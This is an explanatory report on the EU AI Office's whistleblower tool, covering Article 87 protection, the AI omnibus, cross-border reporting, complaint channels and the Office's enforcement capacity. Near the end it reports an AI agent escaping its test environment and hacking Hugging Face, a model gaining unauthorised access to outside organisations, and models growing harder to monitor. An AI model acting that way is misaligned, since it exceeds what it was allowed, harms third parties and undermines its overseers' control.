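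Koivula and Koch credit the SEC's whistleblower programme with more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. That shows that tips can support large cases when an experienced regulator acts on them. But the SEC pays successful whistleblowers, so the total partly reflects an incentive that the AI Office does not offer.

There is little direct evidence about AI employees. AIWI surveyed insiders at leading AI companies in 2025 and concluded that they urgently needed a specialised place to take their concerns. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes two anonymous respondents. One wanted a channel where employees could feel certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate", and the other thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing more routine.

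The announcement does not include the number of people surveyed or how AIWI found them. Employees who answer a whistleblower organisation's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues, and AIWI campaigns for the kind of channel the respondents asked for. The quotations show that some insiders wanted a channel, but they do not show how common that view was or whether those insiders would use one.

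### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out steps providers can take to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds. The third draft, in March 2025, included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. It would also have required companies to tell workers every year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

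The final text of July 2025 moved the subject into Measure 8.3, on promoting a "healthy risk culture". METR lists not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities as one example of how signatories promote that culture, which makes it easier to play down than a separate commitment. Signatories should also inform workers each year of the company's whistleblower protection policy. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, analyses Measure 8.3 in less depth than the rules on who is responsible for risk.

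The Code's wording is nevertheless broader than Article 87 in one respect, because it covers information about systemic risk even where there is no breach. An engineer worried about an internal model could point to it when her employer objects that the company has broken no law. However, the Code is voluntary and does not give her a right to sue if the company breaks its commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, though its employees in the EU can still rely on the Directive.

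The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting also recommended a dedicated channel for reports to the AI Office, according to Koivula and Koch. In mid-2025 it was unclear where to send a report about an AI model. Koivula and Koch thought employees could probably report directly to the EU authorities, but expected the strongest protection to come from reporting through a national authority, which could pass the case to Brussels. In Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, the government had not yet named an authority to receive whistleblower reports about AI.

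## The AI Office's whistleblower tool, November 2025 to December 2026

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool for insiders to send reports about AI models. AIWI called it the first whistleblowing channel in the world for people who work in AI. Like the DSA and DMA tools, it has an online form and a secure inbox that people can use anonymously.

The tool is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, or of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the European Commission's list of such people, which includes current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. The Commission now also mentions people connected to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, but the tool is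 not for people who only use a chatbot at home.

Reports can concern banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems or general-purpose models, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. At the launch, the Commission also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee can therefore use the tool to report a danger even if no rule has been broken, but Article 87 of the AI Act protects only people who report infringements.

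### From the form to an answer

According to AIWI, three AI Office staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with a third party. For example, if an employee reports a hiring tool that a national authority supervises, the AI Office can refer the case to that authority, but it should not pass on the employee's name without their consent.

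Most people will have to gather evidence at work, where their employer may be monitoring them. Koivula and Koch suggest photographing the screen with a personal phone that has its Wi-Fi turned off, because an employer may detect a screenshot. They also recommend writing a dated timeline of events and warn against deleting files. People who are unsure whether a concern is serious can first try Third Opinion, an AIWI service that lets them ask experts questions anonymously without disclosing confidential information.

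According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the AI Office has seven working days to confirm receipt of a report and 14 working days to tell the whistleblower whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI gives the first deadline as seven days, without specifying working days. The difference is small, because seven working days come to between nine and eleven calendar days if there is no public holiday. Hearing nothing after a week does not necessarily mean that the AI Office has ignored the report.

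AIWI rates the tool above those for the DSA and DMA because the AI Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the Whistleblower Directive sets for national authorities, which AIWI says no EU-level body had done before. Its deadlines are another advantage over the DMA tool, for which the Commission set itself none. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge, though it disclosed this and described its role as limited. It also acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

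The deadlines are voluntary, so missing one does not breach the Directive. But they give the whistleblower a date by which to expect a response. A person who has heard nothing after three months therefore has a better argument for going public than someone who used the DMA tool, although it is unsettled whether the Directive's time limits apply to reports to the Commission.

### Eight months without express protection

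The tool opened more than eight months before Article 87 applied. Creatives Unite quotes the Commission as warning that there was "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer" for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. Until 2 August 2026, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep their identities secret.

According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission added that the Directive might already cover some AI-related reports, particularly those on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. For example, an employee who reported that a chatbot company was misusing private conversations could have relied on data protection law.

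AIWI went further and argued that the Directive already covered breaches of the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. Much of the Act does work like one, since providers of high-risk systems must check them against set requirements before selling them. But on product safety, the Directive protects only reports about breaches of the laws listed in its annex, and the AI Act was not listed. Whistleblowers who relied on AIWI's argument would also have found it hard to claim that they had reasonably misunderstood the Directive's scope, because the Commission had published a warning that it did not cover such breaches. They had a stronger claim to protection if the conduct they reported also broke a listed law, as selling an AI toy that endangers children might.

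### What changed on 2 August 2026

Article 87 took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus, had entered into force. It postponed some of the AI Act's duties but kept the general starting date and left Article 87 unchanged.

Whistleblowers still depend on national law to enforce their protection, and it is unclear how many member states have added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws since mid-2025. In a state that has not, a worker's best argument is that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation. DMA whistleblowers can make the same argument about their own provision. Article 87 also leaves unclear whether it protects someone who reported in the spring of 2026 and lost her job that autumn.

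The omnibus created another uncertainty by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company cannot infringe a duty before it applies, and the omnibus has no provision for whistleblowers who report on a duty before that date.

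Suppose that in December 2026 an employee reports that nobody has tested her company's recruitment software for bias. The Act's requirements on this will not apply for another year. If she has evidence that the company will not test the software by then, she could argue that the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen. That argument may fail, because the duties will generally not apply to a system already on the market by December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Her protection would be more secure if the same facts also amounted to a breach of data protection law.

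Whistleblowers can already report breaches of other parts of the Act, including the rules on general-purpose models and the Act's original bans. On 2 December 2026 a new ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An employee whose company sells an image generator for either purpose can now report an infringement.

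### The same report from Dublin and San Francisco

If an engineer in Dublin and a colleague in San Francisco discover that their company released a model with systemic risk in the EU without the safety evaluations that the AI Act requires, both can use the tool. The AI Office promises them the same confidentiality.

Before 2 August 2026 the Dublin engineer had no express protection under the Directive for this report. Irish law might still have protected her, because the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers failures to comply with almost any legal obligation. A colleague in a country whose law only copies the Directive's annex would not have had that protection.

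Since 2 August, Article 87 has given the Dublin engineer the Directive's reversed burden of proof and its exemption from liability. She would enforce these rights in Ireland, because the AI Office cannot give her back her job. She could also report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch point to Ireland's Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, which accepts reports from whistleblowers.

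The August date made no difference to the San Francisco engineer if he has an ordinary Californian contract. *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, points out that the AI Office cannot protect workers in the US from retaliation. The more important date for him was 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it does not cover a report sent only to Brussels. To be protected, he would also have to send his report to one of those recipients, and it would have to meet the law's other requirements.

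AIWI suggests that the San Francisco engineer may qualify for protection under the SEC's whistleblower programme if the missing evaluations mean that the company materially misled its shareholders. He would have to follow a separate procedure, but he would not automatically lose that protection by reporting to the AI Office.

Koivula and Koch write that the Directive covers someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract, and someone based in the EU under a non-EU contract. Citizenship is irrelevant. AIWI's account of the tool mentions only contracts governed by EU law, so an engineer in Dublin with a Californian contract should get legal advice before relying on the Directive.

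AIWI expects some Americans to use the tool anyway, because of its confidentiality rules and the AI Office's expertise. It notes that 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the US. This is good evidence that people will report to a foreign regulator, but a poor guide to how many Americans will use the tool, because the SEC's whistleblowers could hope for a payment.

### The AI Office's remit and the complaint channels

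The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under the omnibus, it is also solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The same applies to AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a start-up that builds recruitment software on OpenAI's model. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems that companies build on their own models, including those for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice.

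A whistleblower's report to a national authority can still reach the AI Office. If the authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers, and if not, why.

In 2026 the Commission also offered two complaint channels, one for AI systems and one for "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the second channel.

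| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider or deployer | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if the person wishes |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | Breaches of the rules on general-purpose models | No |

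An insider who picks a complaint form by mistake could give up anonymity unnecessarily, because both complaint channels require a name and contact details. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential and asks for consent before referring a complaint about an AI system to a national authority.

The complaint tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which cover the documentation, testing and security of general-purpose models. A consumer group that suspects a developer of skipping safety tests on a model therefore cannot use either complaint channel unless the group also builds AI systems on that model. An employee of the developer can use the whistleblower tool.

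### Whether the AI Office can act on a tip

The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

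News emerged in October that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

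*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Some employees will know the answers. If a company left an incident out of its reply, a tip from one of them would show the AI Office what to ask for next.

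It is less certain that such a tip would be protected. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the problem of models that escape during testing. A company could argue that an employee who reported an escape had not reported an infringement. An employee who knows that the company gave the AI Office a false reply is in a stronger position, because the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading information.

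The AI Office can follow up a tip about an AI system in its remit by demanding information and inspecting business premises in the EU before it opens a formal investigation. It can also order a company to preserve documents, which would be useful if an insider warned that managers were about to delete test results.

A formal case also carries a risk for the whistleblower, because the omnibus gives the accused company access to the AI Office's file. The company cannot see confidential information, but the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The omnibus does not reconcile this power with the AI Office's promise to share a whistleblower's identity only with consent. The AI Office can avoid the conflict by using the whistleblower's report only as a lead.

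The European Commission says the AI Office employs more than 125 people, but they include lawyers and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists, and enforcement is only part of their work. The omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

In November 2026, according to Uuk, a group of non-profits, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders about the same weakness. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Tips from insiders can help with this only if the AI Office has staff who can understand a technical claim and ask the right follow-up questions.

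The European Commission does not state on its page about the tool how many reports it has received, and no figure appears to be public elsewhere. The Commission also has not publicly linked any enforcement step under the AI Act to a whistleblower. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about incidents that were already public.
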